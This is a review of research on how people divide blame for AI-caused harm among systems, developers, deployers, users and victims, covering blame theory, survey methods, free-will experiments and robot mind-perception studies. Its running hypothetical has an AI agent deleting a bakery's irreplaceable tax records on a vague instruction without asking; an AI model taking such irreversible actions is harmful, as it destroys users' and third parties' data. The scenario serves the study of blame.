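# How People Assign Blame Among AI Systems, Developers and Users When Harm Occurs

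## What blame is and how researchers measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, advise doctors and judges, and carry out tasks on people's computers, and some of that work ends in harm. Usually several people and companies were involved as well as the AI. Psychologists and legal scholars study how the public divides blame among them all, mostly by describing a harm to a few hundred people and asking who was at fault. The answers matter in American courts, where juries often decide what share of the fault each party bears, and wherever people choose whom to sue, punish or stop trusting.

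In a hypothetical case, a storage company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out instructions on a customer's files by itself. The agent runs on a model that another company built. A bookkeeper types "clear out the old stuff", and the agent deletes files that include seven years of tax records for a bakery, one of the bookkeeper's clients. The bakery had kept no copies.

Five parties could get some of the blame: the AI system, the developer (the company that built the model), the deployer (the storage company, which put the model to work and sold it), the user (the bookkeeper) and the victim (the bakery). Not every study includes all five. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave stories like this one to mock jurors, participants who decide a made-up case as a jury would. They left out the developer because they reasoned that developer and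 deployer are both likely to be corporations and can settle the split between them by contract.

### Cause, blame and liability

Who caused the loss, who is at fault for it and who has to pay for it are separate matters. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, with or without being at fault. The agent contributed to the loss, and so did the bookkeeper, whose message set it going. Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to accept punishment for it.

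In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blame from anger, which can be directed at bad weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong. Blame is directed at someone rather than at an act, and whoever expresses it owes other people a reason. People can call something wrong without being able to explain why, but "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds absurd. Malle and colleagues also avoid basing their theory on the term "responsibility", because researchers have used it to mean causing an outcome, intending it, having a duty to prevent it or deserving blame for it. A survey that asks only who was "responsible" could be measuring any of these.

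Liability can exist without any blame at all. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food-plant manager who followed every safety precaution and still answers in law for tainted meat. American law has several routes from a harm to a bill:

- Negligence is carelessness that causes harm, and Nguyen and colleagues list what it generally requires: a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual link from the breach to the harm, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages.
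- Strict liability needs no carelessness, so that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a person whom a defective product injures can recover money from the seller without proving negligence.
- Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, and the usual case, which Geistfeld (2024) describes, is the employer who answers for what an employee does within the scope of the job.

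If the bookkeeper works for an accounting firm, the firm may have to pay the bakery even though nobody thinks the firm did anything wrong.

Ordinary people do not seem to separate cause, blame and liability as sharply as lawyers do. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about each one separately in two experiments with 200 people each, using stories in which an AI or a human either advised on bail or decided it. Participants judged statements that "the agent's decision led to" the outcome, that the agent "should be blamed" for it, and that the agent "should compensate those harmed". Answers about cause, blame and liability formed one cluster, separate from answers about whose task it was or who had the authority.

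### How people get to blame

In Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame, a person works through a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

Blame begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm, such as the loss of a bakery's records. They then consider whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If a flood destroyed the records, the baker might feel angry or sad but would have no one to blame. The norm also has to apply to the agent, and the agent has to be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all. People disagree about whether an AI system meets that condition, and their answers depend partly on how much of a mind they see in it.

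Once a person has linked the harm to an agent, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons. A bookkeeper who wiped the records to hide a theft gets maximal blame, while one who wiped them because the bakery had asked for it gets very little. If the agent acted unintentionally, blame depends instead on whether the agent should have prevented the harm (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it.

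Most harms that involve AI systems fall under this unintentional branch, at least for the humans. The storage company had an obligation to a paying customer and could have made the agent ask before deleting anything. The bookkeeper had an obligation to the client and could have written a clearer instruction, but may not have known that the agent deletes without asking. The bakery could have kept copies, though it is doubtful that it owed that to anyone. The agent could perhaps have asked what "old" meant. Saying that it *should* have asked sounds natural, but it is not obvious that a program can have an obligation.

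Decent evidence suggests that people follow roughly this order. In experiments that Malle and colleagues summarise, participants read about bad events and could ask anything they liked before deciding who was to blame. They asked mostly about causes when they knew only that something bad had happened, about intention once they knew that an agent had caused it, and about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. The order held in a variant where participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information they were offered. Another experiment used sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take to describe an accident. Participants revised their blame more slowly when the new information was about Eric's reasons, which moved them to the branch for intentional acts, than when it was about whether he could have prevented the injury. All of these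 tests came from the theorists' own laboratory, and Malle and colleagues admit that direct evidence on obligation is sparse.

Other researchers have found similar results in studies of AI. In *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) had participants identify mushrooms with the help of an AI app, then imagine that a wrong recommendation from the app had poisoned a friend. People who thought they could have spotted the mistake blamed themselves more, as the capacity step implies. Nguyen and colleagues found that the factors in the blame model predicted how their mock jurors ranked the fault of victim, user and deployer.

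In Alicke's culpable control model, similar factors all count as forms of control: whether the person chose the act, caused the harm, and wanted or foresaw it. According to the model, people also have quick, half-conscious feelings about whoever is involved, and a bad feeling about someone leads them to exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker evidence, or look for evidence that supports the blame.

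Malle and colleagues argue that information about the event normally produces blame, though emotion can interfere, whereas Alicke sees that interference as a normal part of blaming. One experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) is hard to explain without some interference. Participants named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident more often when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide his parents' anniversary present, even though what he was hiding had no effect on the car. Similarly, a reader who already dislikes AI companies might see the storage company as more of a cause of the bakery's loss than a reader who likes them would, given the same facts.

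### Ratings and shares

Alicke's method there was the vignette experiment, in which researchers write a short story, vary one detail, and compare the judgments that follow. Often they give each version to a different group of people. If they assign people to the groups at random, they can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the detail. In the bakery example, half the readers might learn that the agent had asked for confirmation and the other half that it had not.

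Researchers measure blame in two main ways. Some ask people to rate each party separately, for instance from 0 to 100. Carro and Lagnado (2026) did this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI hacks bank accounts. Average blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. These ratings can total more than 100 because each is made separately. Other researchers ask for shares that must add up to 100, as Nguyen and colleagues did and as juries do when they apportion fault.

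The first column of numbers below gives the opinions of a hypothetical reader of the bakery story. The other columns convert these opinions into shares, assuming the reader keeps the proportions the same.

| Party | Separate rating (0–100) | Share, all five parties listed | Share, only AI and user listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 70 | 25% | 58% |
| Developer | 60 | 21% | – |
| Deployer | 80 | 29% | – |
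| User | 50 | 18% | 42% |
| Victim | 20 | 7% | – |
| Total | 280 | 100% | 100% |

The same reader's opinion can lead to different news reports depending on how blame is measured. In the first column, the AI gets 70 out of 100, so a newspaper could report that people blame it heavily. The newspaper could also report that people blame the AI little, because humans and companies get three quarters of the blame in the second column. When the form lists only two names, the AI again gets most of the blame.

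A party's share of blame can also change for reasons unrelated to that party. If a participant learns that the storage company had warned the bookkeeper about vague instructions, and raises the bookkeeper's rating from 50 to 90, the AI's share falls from 25% to 22% even though its rating stays at 70. Shares also don't show how strongly a participant blames the parties, since rating all five at 10 or all five at 90 gives each a share of 20%. Separate ratings keep this information, but they let a participant give every party the maximum rating, which doesn't help a court divide a single loss.

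People do not always treat blame as a fixed quantity. Nordbye and Teigen (2014), in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, report from earlier research that separate ratings of two partners tend to add up to 100 without prompting. Ratings of more than two do not, unless researchers tell people to distribute a fixed number of points. However, Carro and Lagnado's participants went well past 100 with only two parties. In the mushroom study, which used separate ratings, blame on the AI and blame on oneself were uncorrelated, and people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63). Asking people to divide a fixed total works against both patterns, because whatever one party gains the others must lose.

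Both kinds of score are useful, but they aren't interchangeable. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), a set of studies on self-driving vehicles and robot soldiers, used both and found with each that manufacturers and executives received more blame when the human driver or soldier was less involved. So the choice of scale can change how much blame the AI appears to receive without changing which factors raise or lower blame. Comparing levels of blame across studies is much riskier than comparing those factors.

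Smaller features of the questionnaire may also matter. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), which examines how people blame owners and what they own, suggests but does not test that people may blame a party more when the questionnaire gives them no other party to blame. Votruba (2020) found that people who divide responsibility in percentages differ widely from one another and prefer multiples of ten, so the difference between 20% and 30% may be a single step on the scale they use.

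### Limits of the method

Researchers recruit most participants online. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Carro and Lagnado also used Prolific, and their first study had 50 participants, all native English speakers from Britain or the United States. These groups are small and narrow, and people within them disagree. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the user an average blame rating of 45 on a 100-point scale, but the standard deviation was 34.9, so many ratings were far from 45.

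A single result may also fail to replicate. In the first mushroom study, with 410 participants, those who saw visual explanations of the app's decisions blamed the AI less than those who did not (3.72 versus 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 7). The difference did not reappear in Mara and colleagues' second study, which had 501 participants and used somewhat different explanations.

The facts are also clearer in vignettes than in real events. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had done so that doubts about the facts wouldn't affect the answers. That is sensible in an experiment, but in a real deletion the logs might be missing and the storage company would have its own version of what the bookkeeper typed. People would have to find out who caused what, which a vignette usually states, before they could blame anyone.

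Finally, participants who rate blame only have to state an opinion. Someone who gives the storage company 80 out of 100 doesn't have to sue it, cancel a subscription or persuade other jurors. Malle and colleagues note that people can rate the blame of fictitious characters without feeling any anger, and they distinguish judging blame privately from blaming someone publicly, which others can ask the blamer to justify. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, standards of evidence for blame decline when the critic is anonymous and when the interaction is online, and an online survey comes close to meeting both conditions.

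## Wrongdoers in a fully determined world

When an AI agent deletes a bakery's tax records, its code, its training and the message it received together cause the deletion. If the agent can't be at fault because everything it did traces back to causes outside it, the same argument seems to excuse the bookkeeper who typed a vague instruction. Typing it also had causes, such as a habit of hurrying or a bad night's sleep, and those had causes of their own. Philosophers have long argued over whether a complete chain of causes excuses the person at the end of it, and in the early 2000s a few of them began to put the question to the public, an approach called experimental philosophy. The wrongdoers in their studies are human, which helps because nearly everyone thinks that humans can deserve blame. If blame drops when the description of the causes changes, the description is probably responsible.

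Determinism is the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a million years ago and the laws of nature already fixed everything that happens today, including crimes. Incompatibilists hold that nobody in such a world is fully morally responsible for anything, while compatibilists hold that people still can be. Neither view depends on whether our own world is determined.

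*No Easy Compatibilism* describes the incompatibilist argument that anyone who acted differently in a determined world would have to act against either the actual past or the actual laws of nature, which nobody can do. Compatibilists usually answer that "could have done otherwise" has a weaker sense, which *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* (Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, 2020) calls the conditional ability. For example, the bookkeeper could have written a clearer instruction if they had thought of the bakery, and that can be true in a determined world. Incompatibilists require an unconditional ability to have written it with everything, including the bookkeeper's thoughts, exactly as it was.

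Compatibilists and incompatibilists both used to claim that ordinary people agreed with them. The incompatibilist Robert Kane relied mostly on his own experience when he wrote that "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists".

### Two universes

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before it, going back to the beginning. When John decides to have French fries at lunch, he had to make that decision, given everything that came before. Universe B works the same way except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but with exactly the same past she could have decided on something else. More than 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

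Nichols and Knobe then randomly assigned the students to different questions. Some answered a general question about whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% of them gave the incompatibilist answer that this is impossible. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and murders his wife and three children because he wants a life with his secretary. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down the house with his family inside. Of the students who read about Bill, 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

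If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either, so the two majority answers contradict each other. Perhaps the longer story made students forget that Bill lived in a determined world. Nichols and Knobe tested this with a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family to death, and half the students still said he could be fully responsible.

They suspected that emotion was the cause. To separate its effect from that of judging a particular person, they wrote two more stories, both about particular people. In one, Bill stalks and rapes a stranger. In the other, Mark cheats on his taxes. Each man has done the same thing many times before. The philosopher Scott Kimbrough, who disputes their interpretation, gives the percentages for these two stories.

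| Question about Universe A | Answered "yes, responsible" |
|---|---|
| Can a person be fully morally responsible? | 14% |
| Is Bill, who burns his family to death, fully responsible? | 72% |
| Can Bill, who stabs his family to death, be fully responsible? | 50% |
| Can Bill, who stalks and rapes a stranger, be fully responsible? | 64% |
| Can Mark, who cheats on his taxes, be fully responsible? | 23% |

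When the same two men lived in Universe B, most students said that either could be fully responsible, so they didn't think tax fraud was too trivial to deserve blame. In the determined universe, they excused the tax cheat almost completely but the rapist only partly.

The groups were small, with 44 students in the comparison between the rapist and the tax cheat in Universe A and 41 in the comparison between the general question and the stabbing. The differences are large enough to hold up despite the small samples, and Nichols and Knobe found the same pattern with more realistic material. They described a genetic condition that leads people to do horrible things and that a cheap pill now counteracts. Students held people who had the condition before the pill existed less responsible when asked about them in general than when asked about a man named Bill who had killed his family.

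### Jeremy, Jill, Fred and Barney

Two years earlier, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) had published results in *Surveying Freedom* that looked much more favorable to compatibilism. They surveyed students who had not studied the free will problem, and they avoided the word "determinism" because people in early trials took it to mean the opposite of free will. In their main story, a supercomputer of the next century uses all the laws of nature and the complete current state of the world to deduce, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6:00 PM on January 26, 2195, and he does. Other students read that the computer had correctly predicted Jeremy saving a child from a burning building, or going jogging.

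A critic could object that these students were thinking about prediction and hardly noticed the causation. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wrote a story about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Fred, raised by the selfish Jerksons, finds a wallet with $1,000 in it and keeps the money, while Barney, raised by the kindly Kindersons, finds one too and returns it. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) added a scenario in which the universe restarts again and again from the same conditions, and each time a woman named Jill decides to steal the same necklace at the same moment.

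| Person and act | Acted of their own free will | Deserves blame or praise |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps a wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns a wallet | 76% | 64% |

The jogging figure counts against the view that outrage explains all the compatibilist answers, since jogging doesn't provoke outrage. But students given the jogging scenario judged only free will, whereas Nichols and Knobe asked about full moral responsibility, so the two sets of results are only partly comparable.

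Answers about whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise were less consistent across the three stories, even though the computer and the laws of nature were the same in each. Two thirds said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62% said he could not have chosen to leave the child in the fire, and 57% said he could not have chosen to skip his jog.

Nahmias and colleagues concluded only that philosophers such as Kane could no longer assume that the public agreed with them. They did not claim that people are compatibilists, because a sizeable minority in every study gave the opposite answer.

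The wording seems to matter a lot. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, objected that the contrast with Universe B, where a decision "does not have to happen the way it does", invites readers to think that decisions in Universe A happen no matter what. Determinism doesn't imply that, because a different past would have led to a different decision. On the other side, Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran three studies with preregistered predictions, using stories that stressed that a person in a determined world has only the conditional ability to do otherwise. Ratings of free will and responsibility were largely incompatibilist. The literature is split. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* cites nine papers whose evidence favours natural incompatibilism and seven whose evidence favours natural compatibilism.

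### Is the emotion a mistake?

Nichols and Knobe offer several explanations for why people answer the general question and the question about Bill differently. They favour the performance error model, in which people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but fail to apply it when a horrible crime upsets them. They cite an experiment by Lerner and colleagues in which people who had watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager held careless people in unrelated stories more responsible than people who had watched abstract shapes did. Anger at the bully had nothing to do with the careless people, so it can only have distorted the judgment.

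According to the rival affective competence model, people normally rely on emotion to judge who is responsible, and the general question only elicits a theory they seldom use. Psychopaths and others with blunted emotions often make strange moral judgments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotion only interferes with judgment. Nichols and Knobe also allow for a process that involves no emotion and responds only to concrete cases. When they showed 19 students the contradiction and asked which answer to keep, ten kept the general principle and nine kept the judgment that Bill was guilty.

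Kimbrough defends the competence model. He points out that nobody measured how upset the students were, and that strong feeling is not in itself a sign of error. Someone who cries at a poem can still judge whether it is moving. Being the poet's best friend might bias that judgment, but no such partiality could affect a judgment about an imaginary stranger. He explains the students' response to Mark, the tax cheat, with the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that the worse the act, the fewer excuses people accept. For example, people accept "I didn't see it" as an excuse for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby. Students may likewise accept "It had to happen" from Mark and refuse it from Bill without any malfunction in their judgment.

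That seems at least as plausible as the error model. If Kimbrough is right, the same excuse ("the system was built that way") should count for less as the harm gets worse.

It is also unclear how much emotion affects people's answers. *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?* (Figdor and Phelan, 2015) summarises Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that the rape story is more concrete than the tax story as well as more upsetting, since college students can picture a rape far more easily than a tax fraud. Feltz and Cova (2014) concluded from a meta-analysis of 30 studies that emotional reactions may have little effect on compatibilist answers.

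Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, reply that the studies behind that conclusion compared bad acts with worse ones. They argue that people want to be able to hold wrongdoers responsible, and that even a mild wrong triggers this desire. They call this motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion people want shapes the premises they accept. Across seven studies, they changed details that have no logical bearing on whether determinism and free will are compatible, and people's answers still changed. Asking people to consider that our own universe might be determined made them more compatibilist. In the most telling result, people became less compatibilist after reading a passage arguing that moral responsibility could survive without free will, as if they had less need to defend free will once they could blame people without it.

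This account also fits the answers about Jeremy, since the robbery was the only act for which a majority insisted he could have chosen otherwise. It fits an experiment by Roskies and Nichols (2008) too, in which participants were much readier to deny responsibility in a determined alternate universe than in our own, if ours were also determined. Its weakness is that it is flexible enough to explain the jogging answers by a wish to keep free will in general and the robbery answers by a wish to punish, so it is not obvious what pattern of answers would count against it.

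### Neurons, or thoughts and desires

Nahmias suspected that people who recoil from determinism are recoiling from mechanism, the description of behaviour in terms of neurons, circuits or code, with no mention of beliefs, wants or reasons. He thought philosophers tend to mix mechanism into their accounts of determinism. Typical presentations describe brain states pushing a person about, or a child at an amusement park turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to anything.

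To test this, he invented a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much as we do but have more advanced science. In the version half the readers saw, Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain completely cause every decision, and that genes and physical environment completely cause those processes. In the version the other half saw, Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that genes and upbringing completely cause these mental states. The Ertans are equally determined in both versions.

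Among readers of the neural version, 18% said that Ertans act of their own free will and 19% said that they deserve credit or blame. For the psychological version, the figures were 72% and 77%.

This result separates mechanism from determinism more sharply than any other in this literature, but it should be discounted somewhat. The study had only 49 participants. Nahmias excluded those who failed a check on whether they had understood the story, which was about a third of readers in the neural version. About three quarters of those excluded said that Ertans were free and responsible, often explaining that Ertans are like us and that brain chemistry can't explain everything we do. By a rough calculation, including them narrows the gap from more than 50 points to about 30 on free will and 35 on blame, which is still large. Nahmias also acknowledges that a reader of the psychological version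 could have assumed that Ertans freely choose which thoughts and desires to have, in which case the story had not conveyed determinism.

Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) varied both whether the explanation was neural or psychological and whether decisions were determined. Figdor and Phelan describe the design as a test of whether mechanism rather than determinism drives the judgments. Nadelhoffer and colleagues say the results suggest that people find neural determinism more threatening than determinism as such.

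*Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) calls the suspected confusion "bypassing", the mistaken idea that in a determined world a person's mental states have no effect on what they do. Suppose the bookkeeper lives in such a world and sends the agent a vague message out of a wish to get home. The wish had causes, but it still made a difference, because a bookkeeper who cared more about the bakery than about getting home would have sent a different message. Someone who makes the bypassing mistake thinks that the same message would have gone out whatever the bookkeeper wanted.

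Murray and Nahmias found that many people who deny responsibility in determined worlds also make this mistake, and their statistical analysis suggested that the mistake explains the denial. If so, these people aren't really incompatibilists. They reasonably think that a person isn't to blame if their reasons have no effect on what they do, and they wrongly believe that people in a determined world are like that. But the influence might run the other way. Someone who has already decided that nobody in Universe A is responsible might then agree with any gloomy statement about life there, including that beliefs and wants have no effect.

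### The 2025 exchange

Participants say that the actions of people in a determined universe would not depend on their beliefs and values, and many later studies have replicated this "bypassing" finding. Most researchers treat the answer as a misunderstanding and rewrite their materials to get rid of it. In the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) accepts the finding but thinks that people mean what they say. Participants also say that someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. This seems to reflect a drastic view of what determinism would do to human beings more than a misunderstanding.

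A comparison with computers supports him. When researchers describe a computer in a determined universe and ask whether its output depends on its data and code, people say it does. So people can understand that a process's inner workings matter even when the process is determined, but they don't apply this idea to humans.

The philosopher Sam Murray (not the Murray of the bypassing paper) replied in the comments that people's answers are too inconsistent to express any view. In his research with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, a fair share of participants agreed both that a person in the story would perform the act no matter what and that there was at least a slight chance he would choose not to, even if everything beforehand were exactly the same. Murray takes this as evidence that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, just as they might have no concept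 of nuclear fission. Knobe answered that people have two conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, and that philosophers just spend longer worrying about the conflict. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers alone couldn't show which explanation was right, and neither of them had other evidence that could.

According to Clark and colleagues, in studies that report the figure, between 10% and 60% of participants fail questions that check whether they understood the determinism in the story. The percentages of people who give compatibilist or incompatibilist answers are therefore unreliable measures of settled public opinion. Differences in responses between versions of a story are more useful, and the difference between the neural and psychological versions of the Ertan story is larger than most.

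### Whether this person could choose

A simpler way to test whether determinism matters to blame is to weaken people's belief in free will and see whether they become more lenient. Earlier researchers had reported that they do. But the best-known experiment in this line of research, in which Vohs and Schooler (2008) found that people cheated more after reading an argument against free will, failed to replicate when a large team repeated 100 psychology studies. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) then ran four studies in which they tried several ways to weaken belief in free will, and participants blamed wrongdoers as much as before. Blame changed considerably when the researchers instead varied how capable the particular wrongdoer seemed of choosing.

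Malle also helped develop the Path Model of Blame, and the result fits that model. Under the model, people ask whether this agent could have prevented this harm, which they can do without deciding whether the universe is determined. The model also helps explain the puzzle of Universe A. A general question about everyone gives readers only the causal history to judge by, while the story of Bill, who plans a fire and arranges to be away when it starts, shows a man with reasons and the ability to act on them.

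An older experiment separated a person's reasons for acting from his ability to choose. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2006), as Nichols and Knobe report, told participants about a man whose kidnappers give him a drug that makes it impossible to disobey and then order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along than if he hadn't, but his lack of choice kept the ratings low in both versions.

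Figdor and Phelan go further and conclude from their surveys that people don't regard free will as necessary for moral responsibility. This is another reason to be wary of inferring people's judgments about blame from their answers about free will.

Judges face a version of the question whenever a defence lawyer presents a brain scan or a genetic test. In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, of a convict diagnosed with psychopathy. Some of the judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of the disorder. They gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, against 13.93 years from the others. About 48% of them listed at least one mitigating factor, compared with about 30% of the others, though most judges in the study still listed aggravating factors.

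A mechanistic explanation therefore shortened the convict's sentence by about 8%, a much smaller effect than the sharp drop in blame among readers of the neural Erta story. The comparison is loose, because a sentence also reflects the convict's danger to the public, and a biological cause may make him look more dangerous. Still, testimony about what made a man a psychopath doesn't imply that his plans and wants had no part in the crime, whereas the Ertan neuroscientists left plans and wants out of their explanation altogether.

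### The prediction for machines

If people carry these habits over to AI systems, they would probably not excuse a system just because code and training data cause everything it does. They would probably excuse it if they thought nothing inside it worked as a reason or a choice. One account of the bakery's loss is that the agent weighed two meanings of "old", decided that files untouched since 2020 were clutter, and deleted them. Another is that the message passed through the model's layers and produced a delete command. Both can be true of the same event, but readers of the first would probably blame the agent more. Readers of the second may shift blame to the companies or the bookkeeper, though the experiments on human wrongdoers don't show which.

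Determinism itself may still affect blame. Knobe's computer finding suggests that people expect a determined machine to run perfectly well, but it doesn't show that they would blame the machine for causing harm. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020), participants rated a humanoid machine described as deterministic lower on free will and moral responsibility than an otherwise identical machine that could behave differently on the same inputs. They were also less willing to explain the deterministic machine's behaviour by its beliefs and wants, so even their lower ratings may have been a reaction to its seeming to lack reasons for acting.

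## Robots described as minds or as machines

For a little over a decade, philosophers and psychologists have tested whether people blame a machine more when its description suggests it has a mind. They keep the machine's behaviour the same and change what readers learn about its inner life, its abilities or just its name. They all asked about the machine's responsibility, but only some also asked about the people who built or deployed it, although those are the people who can pay compensation.

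### Agency and experience

Mind perception is how far people see an entity as having a mind. Following a distinction that Gray, Gray and Wegner published in 2007, psychologists usually divide it in two. Agency is the ability to think, plan, be aware of one's surroundings and act on purpose. Experience is the ability to feel, which covers emotions as well as sensations such as pain. (In this sense, a program can be an "AI agent" and have very little agency in most people's eyes.)

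People see some agency in AI systems and hardly any experience. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about AI systems in stories based on real scandals. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), they rated the systems 2.54 for agency and 1.57 for experience on average.

One influential theory links agency to responsibility and experience to protection. A baby, for example, feels a great deal but plans very little, and people protect it rather than blame it, as the Path Model of Blame would also predict. However, Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, point out that punishment and remorse only work if the target can feel, so people might see a robot with feelings as a more suitable target for blame. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, go further and argue that nothing can really matter to a creature that feels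 nothing. They draw on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt.

### Robots with and without feelings

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 adults to imagine humanoid machines that look, talk and act so much like people that only something like an X-ray can tell them apart. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!". In the story, a machine named Sal notices a wallet that a man has left on a coffee shop table, and either returns it or steals it.

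Readers tended to agree that Sal acted of its own free will when it was described as conscious (4.98 on a scale from 1 to 6) and to disagree when it was described as non-conscious (2.97). Their answers about moral responsibility, blame and whether Sal had "decided" to take the wallet followed the same pattern. Free will ratings were similar whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it, so a wish to punish Sal can't explain the difference between the two descriptions.

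It is less clear that feelings explain it. The non-conscious Sal lacked emotions and pain, but it also did not consciously deliberate, so the description removed part of its agency along with its experience. Also, 26 of the 94 readers who judged the non-conscious version did not accept that it made sense for something without consciousness to behave just like a human.

Nahmias and colleagues adapted Shepherd's method in two experiments with American students. In one, 324 students read about robots or humans who did the same things. One character yells and guards a hand after a car door slams on it, another frees a whining dog's paw from a grate, and another can't decide between two breakfast cereals. The students attributed less free will and moral responsibility to the robots than to the humans, and their ratings of the robots averaged near the middle of the scale, perhaps because they were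 unsure. Students who thought the robots were conscious rated them higher on both, but the researchers hadn't assigned that belief, and people who think well of robots might say yes to more questions.

The other experiment randomly assigned 278 students to read about robots that really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or robots that only appeared to. This time neither description included deliberation. The students attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots (p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold of statistical significance), but no more moral responsibility. A further analysis linked the small difference in free will to seeing the robots as capable of emotions such as guilt, pride and anger. Seeing them as able to hear music or smell food did not help explain the difference.

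The large effect of consciousness on responsibility mostly disappeared, possibly because the line about deliberation was missing. If so, agency would be the more important half of Shepherd's description. Another possible reason is that the students judged robots in general, whereas Shepherd's readers judged one robot that had just pocketed or returned a wallet. People also answer general and particular questions about human wrongdoers very differently.

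Neither Shepherd's study nor that of Nahmias and colleagues shows whether people who blame a robot blame others less. Shepherd did not ask about Sal's manufacturer. Nahmias and colleagues asked whether the robots deserved blame relative to their programmers, but they combined the answer with four others into a single score for the robots.

### Changing the label

Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short accident reports and varied only whether they called the cause an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a sharp metal rod that the robot (or machine) is moving along a production line pierces the shoulder of a worker who is repairing a conveyor belt. The reports contained no hint of what the robot chose or knew.

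Among 145 readers, the robot received 0.29 points more blame than the machine on a 7-point scale. Readers also saw more agency in the robot, which accounted for about half of the difference in blame. When the study was repeated with 143 people, the gap was 0.35 points. These participants also rated how able the robot or machine was to feel. Both scored close to the minimum, so this couldn't explain why robots received more blame. Because the label changed two things at once, the word "autonomous" may have affected blame more than the word "robot".

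Although readers placed extra blame on the robot, they blamed the manager who was directly responsible for employees' safety about equally under both labels, with a negligible difference of 0.03 of a point.

In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's abilities instead of its name. They told 282 people about ABTAC, an armed humanoid robot that soldiers take on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. In circumstances that are not fully clear, it fires its machine gun and fatally wounds a civilian girl. One version of ABTAC had advanced senses and needed less human oversight, and the other mostly had cameras, microphones and motion sensors.

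| Who received the blame (1–7) | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The better robot got more blame, and the officer and the operator got about as much as before, always far more than the robot.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports a driving experiment that had a different result. In its scenario, a driver is at a junction in bad visibility while another car with right of way approaches. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and in some versions the assistant is switched off. The 746 participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a slider from −100 to 100.

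When a crash happened with the assistant on, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower than when the assistant was off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver's lower rating may be surprising, since the driver had been warned. Whether the warning was speech or vibration made no difference. Participants also described the assistant as a tool, even though people don't usually hold tools responsible.

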